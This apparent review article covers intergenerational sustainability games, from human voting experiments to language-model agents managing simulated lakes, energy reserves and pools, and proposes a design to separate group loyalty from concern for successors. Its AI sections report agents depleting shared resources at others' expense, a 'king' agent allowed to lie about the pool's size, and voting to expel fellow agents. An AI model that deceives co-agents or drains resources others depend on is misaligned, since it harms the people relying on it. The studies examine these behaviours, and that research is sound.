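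Talking before the vote seems to help more. Koirala, Timilsina and Kotani (2021), in *Deliberative forms of democracy and intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, used a similar game and found that majority voting alone generally did not lead to sustainable choices. Groups made sustainable choices more often when they discussed the decision first, and much more often when they also had to account for it to later groups. The voting rule was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the differences. But discussion can change votes through persuasion or embarrassment as well as concern for later groups, and people who must justify themselves to successors may want to look good.

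Giving some voters extra votes can even make the others more selfish. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) describes such an experiment with 54 visitors to a university festival. Two members of each group of three represented the present generation and voted on how to divide money with the third, who represented the future and had no vote.

| Option | Each present member receives | Future member receives |
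|---|---|---|
| Present-oriented | 1,400 yen | 600 yen |
| Equal | 1,000 yen | 1,000 yen |
| Future-oriented | 600 yen | 1,400 yen |

When each present member had one vote, 19 of the 36 chose the present-oriented option. The equal division would have cost a group's two present members 800 yen in total and given the future member only 400 yen more, so even a voter who cared equally about all three people might have rejected it.

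One present member in each group then received a second vote to cast for the future member. Of the 18 present members who still had one vote, eight had previously chosen one of the two more generous options, and four of those eight now switched to a less generous one. Earlier experiments with students, including *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation*, had found similar switches.

This result does not fit well with the idea that generous votes are mainly a way to express generosity at little cost. The members with one vote now usually had less influence, because the other member could outvote them. A generous vote should therefore have put less of their earnings at risk and become more common. They may instead have wanted to protect their earnings against an extra vote that they expected to go to the future member. With only eight people, the result is weak evidence.

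Other forms of voting have also failed. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2016) in which groups cooperated less when elected representatives decided for them. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* summarises an online experiment in which 2,000 parents voted on a donation to organisations working for a better future, and the median proposal applied to everyone. The donation was smaller when parents of younger children could make a second proposal on their children's behalf.

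### From online players to countries

The high survival rates in the original experiment come only from people who had understood the rules. Hauser and colleagues worried that the complicated instructions for partial voting would screen out more people than those for the other versions of the game, leaving a more capable group in that condition. So they gave everyone two quizzes, one on their own version and one on another. Only 54% passed both (49% in the partial-voting condition), and the researchers excluded everyone else from the analysis.

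This reduces the risk that players destroyed the pool by mistake, but it also removes people who would have a vote in any real decision. Suppose those who failed had picked a number from 0 to 20 at random, so that 52% of them chose 10 or below. If they made up 46% of voters, the share of votes for restraint would fall from 88% to about 72%. A median vote would then save the pool in about 86% of generations instead of 99%. That is still far better than having no vote, but half the pools would be gone after about five generations.

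Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and found that those with higher scores on a democracy index tended to score higher on an index of energy sustainability. Democracy scores accounted for 36% of the variation in sustainability scores. The relationship remained but was much weaker after they adjusted for national income, inequality, corruption and several other factors.

They describe this evidence as preliminary and stress that a correlation cannot show that democracy is the cause. The energy index is also a poor measure of concern for successors, because it combines environmental performance with energy security and affordability, which both benefit people alive today. The democracy score accounted for only 21% of the variation in environmental performance alone. Citizens of a democracy also do not normally vote on how much of a resource each of them may use. They mostly elect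 representatives, who can choose policies that benefit present voters, and no country's vote binds its neighbours.

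## Language-model agents in shared-resource simulations

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a large language model, carries out the action in the model's reply, and then describes the new situation. Researchers have put groups of these agents in charge of simulated lakes, pastures and energy supplies to see whether the resources last. Many of these simulations build on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

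GovSim is a repeated version of the ordinary commons game in which the same five agents use the same resource every month and no later users inherit it.

### How GovSim works

In the fishery scenario, five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake. Each month has the same steps.

1. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish and starts full.
2. Each agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
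3. The program reveals each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.
5. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise a new month begins, up to a maximum of 12.

In the other two scenarios, the agents are shepherds on a shared pasture or factory owners who pollute a river, but the arithmetic is the same. From a full stock, the group can take 50 units a month, or 10 per agent, without shrinking the stock. At that rate, each agent collects 120 units over 12 months. If the group takes everything in the first month, each agent collects 20 on average.

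Piatti and colleagues told the agents that each fisherman wants "to optimize his income in the long run over many months" and did not mention a final month. An agent that follows these instructions therefore has a selfish reason to preserve the fish stock and knows of no last month in which to catch all the remaining fish.

### Results from 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2024, with five runs in each of the three scenarios.

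| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| All others | 0 of 15 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

GPT-4 Turbo preserved the lake in all five fishery runs but lost the pasture in all five pasture runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture is harder because agents must track both sheep and grass. An agent's regard for others should not depend on whether the story is about fish or sheep, so this difference is better evidence about the agents' understanding than about their motives.

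When the researchers removed discussion for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22%. When the agents could talk, most of their conversations led to agreement on limits at or below what the resource could sustain.

The researchers also tried universalization, a moral test based on the question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. But the program had calculated that amount to be the sustainable limit, so the agents may have held back because they thought about everyone doing the same, or simply because they now had the right number. Giving agents the number without the moral test would help separate these explanations.

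### Depletion that hurts the agents themselves

The agents that emptied the lake needed it themselves the following month. A selfish agent that planned ahead would also preserve the lake, so preserving it is not evidence of concern for others. Emptying it is not evidence of indifference to absent people either, because everyone who depends on the lake is present in the simulation.

An agent that takes even slightly too much can end up with far less fish overall. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10, and everyone takes 10 from then on. The lake starts the next three months with 80, 60 and 20 tons, and the fish run out in the fourth month. The agent that took more ends up with about 44 tons instead of 120.

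A selfish agent should not always hold back, though. If the other four are about to empty the lake, any fish it leaves will go to them. An entirely selfish group can therefore empty the lake because its members do not foresee the consequences, or because they foresee them but cannot rely on one another to hold back. An agent might also disregard its long-run goal and ask for a lot of fish out of habit.

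In another test by Piatti and colleagues, four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the welfare of others. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the selfish newcomer began with a large catch but cut back in later months after talking with the others.

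Short problems given to the models outside the simulation also provide direct evidence of poor foresight. Even the best model chose a sustainable harvest at most 30% of the time when it had no group to talk to. Differences in these scores accounted for 92% of the variation in how long each model's resource survived. Stronger models tend to do better on many kinds of problem, so this correlation does not prove that foresight in particular was decisive. But a model that usually picks an unsustainable harvest on its own can deplete a lake without any ill will.

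Prompting agents to explicitly consider future consequences seems to help them sustain a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) mentions an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in which agents prompted this way sustained the resource better than short-sighted agents in repeated commons games. Those consequences include the agents' own later harvests, so better planning could explain the improvement without any change in how much the agents valued others.

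### A shared energy reserve

Newer models still deplete shared resources in some settings. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Draining the Energy Commons* with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of one model play small electricity producers that have a surplus by day and a shortfall at night. Each needs 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from a shared reserve, for a group total of 11 kWh.

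The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. If it contains S kWh, it gains r × S × (1 − S/60) in the next round, where r is a growth rate that the researchers set. This gain is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. Heavy use also wears down the reserve's capacity.

The researchers instructed each agent to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run. They warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce its future capacity, but did not ask the agents to protect it or tell them that there would be 24 rounds. The agents could not communicate. The table shows how far, on average, the reserve was below the level at which it replenishes fastest.

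| Most the reserve can gain per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could meet their needs and overused it when it could not. In the bottom row, 29 of the 30 runs ended with the reserve practically empty. More than 93% of the electricity these groups had to draw from the public grid came in the second half of the run, so the agents faced the consequences of their own earlier choices.

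Preserving the reserve would have required only a small cut in electricity use. In the scarcest condition, the group needed 1.83 kWh more per round than the reserve could replace. Each agent could have covered its share by using 0.46 kWh less, under 5% of its 10 kWh night-time demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how agents that cared only about their own supply would behave. If these agents valued each round at 95% of the one before, they preserved the reserve in every condition. At 90%, they drained it about as badly as the models did. The researchers therefore compare the models to impatient optimisers. They add that limited planning, partial understanding of how the reserve renews itself, and a failure to coordinate could all have produced the same result.

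Another possible cause is the agents' unstated guesses about how long the run would last. The percentages in the calculation can also be read as the chance of another round, like δ in the IGG. A 90% chance gives an expected ten rounds, and the 94% chance that was enough for the selfish agents to preserve the reserve gives about 17. An agent that expected the run to end soon could therefore drain the reserve without planning badly.

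Increasing the models' reasoning effort in the scarcest condition did not reliably reduce the shortfall, which fell from 45.5% to 10.2% for Gemini but did not clearly change for GPT or Grok. Borah describes a related 2025 simulation in which reasoning models were more likely than other models to free-ride and to avoid paying to punish free-riders.

Most newer models in these commons simulations are small, inexpensive versions, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

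### Coordination without discussion

Better instructions about how to share the work can improve survival a great deal. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Scene* by running GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and no discussion between agents. With a plain prompt, the resource lasted about 27% of the maximum time. With the researchers' coordination method, it lasted about 85%. (These figures appear to be average shares of the 12 rounds, so they are not comparable with the shares of successful runs in Piatti and colleagues' experiment.)

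The method asks each agent to work out whether the group should converge on the same target, divide it, or take turns. Each agent then takes the part that matches its label, from A0 to A4. The model and resource were the same with both prompts, so the large difference suggests that much of the original failure came from poor understanding and coordination.

Agents that agree on how to divide a resource can still deplete it if they take too much in total. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the method that deals with agents' roles, survival fell to 58%, which they attribute to the agents dividing the full capacity among themselves. For example, five agents that each take 20 tons share the lake equally but empty it.

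The researchers also tried three methods that have agents predict what the others will do. They argue that an agent that expects others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, much as pessimistic players do in human games. One method reduced survival to 16%, but the other two raised it to 32% and 47%, so predicting others' actions evidently does not always start a race to take more.

### Groups of hundreds

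Restraint is harder to sustain in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in plain language and then turn them into code. The researchers asked for some strategies that served the group and others that served the individual, so they reflect the instructions as well as the models' tendencies.

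In one study's commons game, a player who switches from a restrained harvest to an intensive one gains immediately, but the whole group shares the resulting loss of later harvests. Each player bears about a quarter of that loss in a group of four, but only 1/64 in a group of 64. The researchers simulated users who copied whichever combination of model and instructions earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total earnings (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four reached 91% and groups of 64 reached 15%.

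Willis and colleagues call each cycle of copying a generation. Each generation inherits strategies from the previous one, but not the remaining fish or forest, because every game starts with a full stock.

Total earnings are highest if all players hold back for 19 rounds and then take everything in the 20th, which leaves nothing for their successors. High earnings in such a game are therefore not evidence that the players would leave anything for others.

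### Bosses and kings

Borah's simulation, SovSim, gives one agent more power than the others. Four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to a maximum of $120. They play for up to 12 rounds and, unlike the agents in GovSim, know how many rounds remain.

In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 per round. A boss has the same limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In another version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

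| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of these six models always preserved the pool as equals, in clear contrast with the 2024 GovSim results, but the payoffs also differ. An agent earns one point for every $3 it takes, while every $3 left in the pool immediately earns each of the four agents 0.75 points. Taking $3 therefore earns an agent only 0.25 points more than leaving it, even before the agent considers later rounds.

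A king who empties the pool early also lowers his own score. If the other three take $15 each, a king who takes the remaining $75 earns 25 points once, while one who takes $15 every round earns 20 points each time, or 240 over the whole game. The highest-scoring of these plans is to take $15 in each of the first 11 rounds and the remaining $75 in the last, for a total of 245.

In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the kings took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the final one. That last round suggests that they had held back at least partly to protect their own income, even though their earlier restraint looks considerate.

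Lack of knowledge does not fully explain the early collapses. When Borah asked the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over time, all six chose correctly at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount in all 50 problems that tested this skill, yet its groups collapsed almost immediately under a king. Borah concludes that the powerful agent's behaviour, rather than poor reasoning, caused the collapses. But recognising the better of two plans in a test is easier than thinking of it during a game, so the models may still have failed to use what they knew.

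### Agents that vote on laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds binding laws to a GovSim fishery. Five agents write laws as short computer programs, test them and put them to a majority vote. A law can limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out if its catch and savings cannot cover this.

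The eight models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each model played five runs in every condition, which makes 40 runs per condition.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch when the lake is full | Catch that five agents need | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Declining | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
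| Severely declining | falls to 28 | 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

A run had to last all 12 rounds to count as a success. Even in the abundant fishery, almost half of the runs without laws failed. Laws seemed to help there, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). When fish were scarce, laws made no significant difference.

Median voting had a much larger effect in the human IGG, where it saved every pool in the main version. This may be partly because a median vote always produces a binding limit, whereas Rehm's agents had to propose a law and then win a majority for it. They adopted only about a quarter of the 2,171 laws they proposed, including 35% of the proposals to limit catches.

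Unlike voters in the IGG, Rehm's agents need the lake again in the next round, so even a selfish agent has good reason to vote for a catch limit that binds everyone. A vote for a limit in Rehm's game is therefore not evidence of concern for later users.

In the severely declining fishery, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. The agents often proposed laws to expel a named member, but across all three fisheries they adopted only 1.6% of them. Allowing extended reasoning raised the number of successful runs in the severely declining fishery from 1 to 11 out of 40, and all 11 involved expelling members. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start also led to 11 successes, and all five agents remained in ten of them.

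The way Rehm presented a law strongly affected how agents voted. In one test, agents voting on nearly identical versions of a law that expelled a member approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the member who would be expelled immediately, but 55% of the time when the expulsion came later and the preview showed no effects. In another test, changing one sentence of framing raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Wording may have influenced the human voters in the IGG too, but swings this large make a single version of a ballot a poor guide to what a model values.

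### Giving the human games to models

No separate group inherits the resource in any of these simulations. Researchers could easily have models play the IGG, with five new agents in each generation. But a model's choice of 10 units would not mean the same thing as a person's.

A human player who takes 10 units instead of 20 gives up 50 cents, but a language model loses no money by taking less. In GovSim, for example, the fishermen earn a thousand dollars per ton, but these earnings are fictional. Units matter to a model only to the extent that its instructions or training lead it to pursue them. If researchers tell it to maximise its own units, restraint may mean that it misunderstood or disregarded the instruction. If they give it no goal, taking 10 may not involve any sacrifice.

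The successors may also be fictional. In experiments with people, researchers recruit and pay the next group, but a model is usually only told that five more players will follow. If it takes everything because it doubts that they exist, it has not shown indifference to real people, and if it holds back, it may be writing what a considerate character would do in the story. Researchers could make the beneficiaries real by paying human participants according to what the agents leave. They would still need to test whether the model believed this, for instance by varying the evidence that the payments take place.

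Using later copies of the same model as successors causes another difficulty. The copies are separate players in the program, but a model might treat their earnings as its own. It would then have a stake in what later players earn, and the copies would not be outsiders.

The model's training data may also include descriptions of the IGG, which Hauser and colleagues published in 2014. A model trained on these may recognise the rules and repeat the cooperative answer. Changing the story and the numbers would make this less likely, though a model could still recognise the general idea.

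A model may simply divide any target equally, even if it doesn't recognise the game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game similar to the climate game of Jacquet and colleagues. Six players with 40 units each again need to pay in 120 in total, which is 20 each if they split it equally. If they fall short, a disaster destroys their remaining savings with a probability that the researchers set.

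The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four contributed even when the chance of disaster was zero and their contributions achieved nothing. Replacing words such as "disaster" and "climate account" with neutral ones did not change this. Most models contributed less at zero risk once the researchers told them that only the player's own final payoff mattered. Several models correctly identified which strategy earned more at different levels of risk but hardly changed their contributions.

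The same habit could preserve an IGG pool. A model given a limit of 50 units and five players may take 10 only because 50 divided by five is 10. A control with no successors that still mentions the 50-unit limit would reveal this.

Researchers can give the same model every version of a game without letting it remember earlier ones, so they can compare its choices alone with its choices in a group. Bayle and colleagues could not make this comparison with their participants. Researchers can also check whether the model takes 20 units when told to maximise its own earnings. If it still takes 10, its choice of 10 without that instruction is no evidence that it cares about successors.

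## Telling concern for successors from loyalty to the present group

A player who leaves units in a shared pool may be doing so for the present group rather than for those who come later. A selfish player values only their own units. A group-loyal player also values what contemporaries receive, but not what later players receive. A player who cares for successors values what later players receive as well.

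Two weights describe these dispositions. Loyalty, α, is the weight a player puts on one unit for a contemporary relative to one unit for itself, and β is its concern for successors. A selfish player has both weights at zero, a group-loyal player has only a positive α, and a player who also cares for successors has a positive α and β. For a language-model agent, the weights describe only a pattern in its choices, whether or not it feels anything.

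### When restraint helps everyone

In most commons games, the units a player leaves in one round help people who will still be playing in the next. In the commons game that Willis and colleagues gave to language models, a full stock recovers completely by the next round if every player holds back, but only to five-eighths of its full size if half of them harvest intensively. The same players then harvest the recovered stock, so a player loyal to the group would hold back for their sake. If newcomers were about to join, a player who cared about them would also hold back, so we could not tell from a player's restraint which motive was behind it.

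*Non-kinship successors for resource sustainability* (Timilsina, Kobayashi and Kotani, 2022), a working paper, describes an experiment in rural Nepal that shows how hard it is to distinguish the two motives. The participants used common resources in their daily lives. Groups of four shared a pool of 120 units, and whatever they left grew by half before the next round. The game had a 5% chance of ending after each round. In some groups, the same four people stayed throughout. In the others, each member had a 10% chance of leaving after every round, and either a newcomer took the empty place or it stayed empty.

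Groups in which newcomers replaced departing members sustained the pool 2.5 times as long as groups that lost members without replacing them, and groups with fixed members sustained it 3.1 times as long. Self-interest does not easily explain the effect of newcomers. A player who leaves one unit in the pool, and expects everyone to split the whole pool in the next round, gets back about 0.32 units on average if newcomers replace departing members and 0.36 if they don't, because fewer people then share the pool.

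Timilsina and colleagues conclude that successors who are not relatives can bring out altruism. But the newcomers shared the pool with the remaining members, so restraint helped both. The groups without newcomers also shrank, and their game ended when only one member was left, which would happen after about 11 rounds on average even with a healthy pool. Members of a shrinking group may also have expected the others to take what they could before leaving.

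### Voting to enrich the group

The IGG avoids this overlap because restraint brings the present group no money. Without a vote, a player who takes 20 units instead of 10 is the only one who gains. Selfish and group-loyal players therefore both take 20.

With a median vote, the result applies to all five players. Suppose two of the other four vote for 10 and two vote for 20, so that the fifth vote is pivotal. A vote for 20 gives the voter 10 extra units and the four contemporaries 40 extra units in total. It costs successors an expected 200 units if later groups would sustain the pool, or 80 if the next group would empty it. In the first case, the voter should choose 10 if

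200β > 10 + 40α.

The table shows how much concern for successors a pivotal player needs in order to choose 10.

| Loyalty to contemporaries (α) | β needed without a vote, if later groups sustain the pool | β needed with a vote, if later groups sustain the pool | β needed with a vote, if the next group empties the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

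If later groups would sustain the pool, a player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would take 10 units when choosing individually but vote for 20 units each. A single vote rarely decides the outcome, but this reduces the expected gains and losses in the same proportion, so the required β stays the same.

People may therefore vote to deplete the pool out of generosity to their own group, at the expense of future users. Hauser and colleagues describe voting as a way for a prosocial majority to override a selfish minority, but some of the 12% who proposed more than 10 units may have wanted their contemporaries to earn more. In an ordinary commons, loyalty instead favors a binding limit, because the limit makes the whole present group better off.

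Loyalty may also help explain why so few students in Katsuki and Hizen's Japanese experiment voted for the sustainable option. The larger sum gave the voter an extra 300 yen and the other two group members an extra 600 yen between them.

Loyal players might also care about their contemporaries' wishes rather than their contemporaries' earnings. When the fifth vote in the IGG is pivotal, two of the other four players have voted for restraint, and a vote for 20 gives those two money they had chosen to forgo.

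Experimenters could test for loyalty by paying one voter a fixed sum whatever the group decides. A selfish voter would then have no preference, while one loyal to the group would vote for 20 so that contemporaries earned more. A voter who cared about successors would vote for 10 if later groups would sustain the pool and β was more than a fifth of α.

### A design for AI agents

In the review article *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (2025) noted that studies of interaction between people and AI had not yet focused on intergenerational dilemmas. The design below is a proposal based on existing evidence, not a completed experiment. It combines a growing stock like that of Testori and Lo Iacono, the comparison of returning and new players from Sherstyuk and colleagues, and the use of people deciding alone from Bayle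 and colleagues.

1. The pool starts at its maximum of 120 units, and the agents know that they will play three rounds.
2. A lone agent can take up to the whole pool in each round. In a group of four, each agent can take up to a quarter of it.
3. Whatever the agents leave grows by half after each round, up to 120 units.
4. After the third round, one of three things happens to the stock. The program deletes it, new agents inherit it for three rounds of their own, or the same agents return and play three more rounds with it.

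The agents know in advance which of these will happen. Leaving 80 units refills the pool, because 80 × 1.5 = 120. A lone agent that wants as many units as possible and has no later use for the pool takes 40 in each of the first two rounds and all 120 in the third, for a total of 200. If it takes only 40 in the third round, leaving 80, its total falls to 120 but it passes on a full pool.

The next table shows the predicted number of units left after the third round, before they grow again. It assumes that all members of a group are the same type and know this. The group-loyal agent has an α of 1, and the agent that cares about successors has both α and β equal to 1. The agent that cannot plan treats every round as the last and takes as much as it can.

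| Agent | Alone, nobody inherits | Alone, new agent inherits | Alone, same agent returns | Group, nobody inherits | Group, new agents inherit | Group, same agents return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish planner | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group-loyal planner | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Planner that cares for successors | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Agent that cannot plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

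Selfish planners in a group empty the pool in the first round because each unit a planner leaves grows to 1.5 units, of which it can take only a quarter in the next round. Group-loyal planners leave 80 units after each of the first two rounds and empty the pool in the third if they will not return. Testori and Lo Iacono's groups behaved similarly when they had neither successors nor a bonus. The stock in early rounds can therefore show loyalty, but only the last round distinguishes loyalty from concern for successors.

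Testing a lone agent that expects to return checks whether it can plan ahead. By leaving 80 units, the agent gives up 80 now but gets 200 later, so even a selfish planner should leave them.

The amount that a lone agent leaves for successors also gives a rough estimate of β. Suppose the successors plan well and use up the pool by their last round. The first units they inherit are worth the most to them, about 3.4 each, because those units have room to grow three times. Further units are worth less because a larger pool reaches its maximum sooner.

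| β of a lone agent | Units it should leave for successors |
|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.44 | about 36 |
| 0.44 to 0.67 | about 53 |
| Above 0.67 | 80 |

### Why the difference matters more than the stock

The main measure is the final stock with successors minus the final stock without them. Suppose researchers run two models many times, each as a lone agent, and obtain these averages.

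| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Final stock when successors inherit it | 70 | 30 |
| Final stock when nobody inherits it | 55 | 0 |
| Difference | 15 | 30 |

Model A leaves its successors more than twice as much as Model B does, but it also leaves 55 units when nobody will use them. Perhaps it habitually takes small amounts, or fails to detect that the last round has come. Having successors raises its final stock by only 15 units, compared with 30 for Model B.

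An agent acting only from habit can leave a larger stock than one who cares about successors. If it takes 20 units every round, it leaves 100 at the end, compared with the 80 that a caring planner leaves. But it leaves 100 whether or not anyone inherits them, so the difference between the two conditions is zero.

Researchers should record a final stock of zero for any pool that collapses early. If they excluded those runs, they would compare only agents that had already held back for two rounds, and those agents might differ between the two conditions.

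An agent that cares about successors can still show a difference of zero. It may fail to see that the stock will regrow, in which case it should also do badly when it expects to return. Or it may dislike emptying the pool so much that it leaves 80 units even without successors, and then successors cannot benefit from any further restraint. Something like this may have happened with Bayle and colleagues' lone deciders, about 65% of whom held back even in the last generation.

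Groups add uncertainty about what contemporaries will do, but less than in the IGG. In the last round, nobody can take another agent's quarter, so every unit that one agent leaves reaches the successors, up to the 80 they can use. Other agents can still ruin the pool in the first two rounds. If a model's difference is 80 units when it decides alone but only 20 in a group, the cause is more likely to be its expectations about the others than a lack of concern for successors.

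### Checks on the design

The program must tell agents in both conditions, equally often, that 80 units will refill the pool, so that agents with successors are not the only ones with a number to aim for.

Mentioning successors may itself prompt restraint, because a model may have learned from its training data that people approve of leaving something for the next generation. A further control could mention a next group but give it a full pool whatever the present agents leave. Suppose a model leaves 10 units when there is no next group, 30 when the next group gets a full pool anyway, and 50 when the next group inherits what is left. The mention of successors then accounts for the increase from 10 to 30, and only the increase from 30 to 50 is evidence of concern for what successors receive.

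The agents must also understand the rules. Researchers could ask them to calculate the next stock from a given harvest, but a correct answer is not enough, because models in Borah's simulation that recognised the sustainable plan in a test still emptied the pool in the game. The condition in which a lone agent returns is a better check because the agent has to use its knowledge.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, address the same problem statistically. They estimate a model's preferences together with its tendencies to look only one round ahead, discount later rounds, repeat its last choice or choose at random. This lets them attribute a low contribution to poor planning rather than selfishness if the model's other choices support that reading. When they compared choices in games with predictions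 from simpler tasks, they used only the final round, because no later rounds remain to plan for. The last round of the proposed design has the same advantage if the pool survives that long.

To measure beliefs, researchers could ask each agent how much it expects the others to take. The question might change the agent's choice, so they should ask it in only half the runs. Abels and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing each model with a scripted partner and telling the model the partner's rule.

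The agents' instructions are harder to get right. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. When the models played each dilemma only once, all the recent ones almost always chose the selfish option, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four. These results show how the models pursue a selfish goal, but not whether they would be selfish without one. In the proposed design, the same instruction would effectively set β to zero.

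An agent with no goal, however, may sacrifice nothing by leaving units. A lone agent that leaves many units when nobody will inherit them would be a sign of this. One compromise is to tell the agent to collect units for a client, without telling it whether others matter. The experiment would then measure how the agent weighs successors against the client, which is closer to how people use AI agents but is not the same as self-sacrifice.

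Wording can matter as much as the goal. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide money between themselves and another participant, who had no say. Most models tended to split it equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Longer system prompts, the background instructions a developer gives a model, made several models more generous. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the researchers wrote "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

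Einwiller and colleagues used ten neutral versions of each request and repeated each version ten times. The proposed design needs a similar safeguard, and it should calculate the difference in final stocks separately for each version. Subtraction removes the effect of a phrase that makes an agent take less in both conditions, but not the effect of a phrase that makes the agent generous only when somebody would benefit.

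### From games to real decisions

Hauser writes that AI can take part in intergenerational dilemmas as one of the players or set the rules for human players. He expects more from the second role, because none of the studies he reviews found that adding AI players raised cooperation much above the level people reach among themselves.

Hauser's main example of a rule-setter comes from *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). In that experiment, an allocation rule distributes money from a shared pool, which starts at 200 units, to four players, who each choose how much to return. The game lasts for an unknown number of rounds, and nobody inherits what remains. According to Hauser, a trained AI planner sustained cooperation better than the human-designed rules. It shared the money in proportion to players' contributions when the pool was small, and more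 equally as the pool grew.

Because the pool had no later users, the planner's success shows only how well it served the present players. A planner that pursued only their earnings would behave like the group-loyal agent. If it knew which round was the last, it would have reason to give away the entire pool.

Hauser suggests including the outcomes of many generations in the planner's goal. Someone would have to decide how much weight each generation gets. Surveys could supply the weights, but Hauser notes that people tend to care less about those who are socially distant, and that future generations are more distant than people in need today. An AI system that copied these preferences would also copy a low β. Setting the weights by moral argument instead could help future people more, but it raises the question of how far a planner may override the wishes of the people it governs.

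Hauser also proposes AI mediators that help older and younger people agree on investments such as clean energy. This could work well while both are alive to take part, but later generations cannot join the negotiation. A mediator designed only to reach agreement among those present could produce the equivalent of a unanimous vote for 20 units. He also warns about AI's own energy use, which burdens future people even when the AI is meant to help them.

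The proposed game could show whether a model leaves more of the resource when successors depend on it, but the result might not predict what the model does elsewhere. Abels and colleagues found large differences in models' choices even between simple tasks. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, first without telling them what to value. When the models made one-off choices between outcomes, they seemed to value a partner's earnings about as much as their own and to give the environment considerable weight. In three strategic games, the models gave the partner's earnings almost no weight and the environment much less than before. In the common-pool game, all three gave the environment a weight close to zero.

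Explicit instructions also had uneven effects across games. The researchers told the models to care only about the environment and then inferred an average weight of 0.99 out of 1 in a game about avoiding a collective loss, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. There was some consistency, though, since estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others.

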